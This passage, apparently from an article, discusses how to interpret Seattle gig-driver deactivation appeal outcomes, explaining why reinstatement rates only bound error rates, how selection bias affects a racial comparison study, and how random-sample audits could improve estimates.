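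The 80% reinstatement rate in Seattle doesn't mean that 80% of deactivations were wrong, even among the cases the centre handled. Reversals, excluding those based on new paperwork, give only a minimum number of mistakes. A platform might deactivate 10,000 drivers, of whom 1,000 appeal and 800 get their accounts back, 400 of them because of new paperwork. If the platform was right about the 200 who lost, its error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 94%, depending on how many of the 9,000 drivers who didn't appeal were wrongly deactivated.

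Comparing groups within one appeals process may be more useful. Schwartz and colleagues found that drivers of colour and white drivers were deactivated at similar rates, but that drivers of colour got their accounts back more often. They interpreted this to mean that platforms deactivated drivers of colour more often for resolvable problems. This is reasonable, but it assumes that both groups brought similar cases to the centre. If white drivers more often solved simple problems by contacting Uber themselves, they would have brought mainly hard cases to the centre and won fewer of them. Lyft objected that the study ignored the other ways to request a review.

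Starting in June 2027, Seattle will be better able to estimate the error rate because the city can begin asking whether companies had a permissible reason for deactivating couriers. To make that estimate, it would have to investigate a random sample of deactivations as well as those that couriers complain about.
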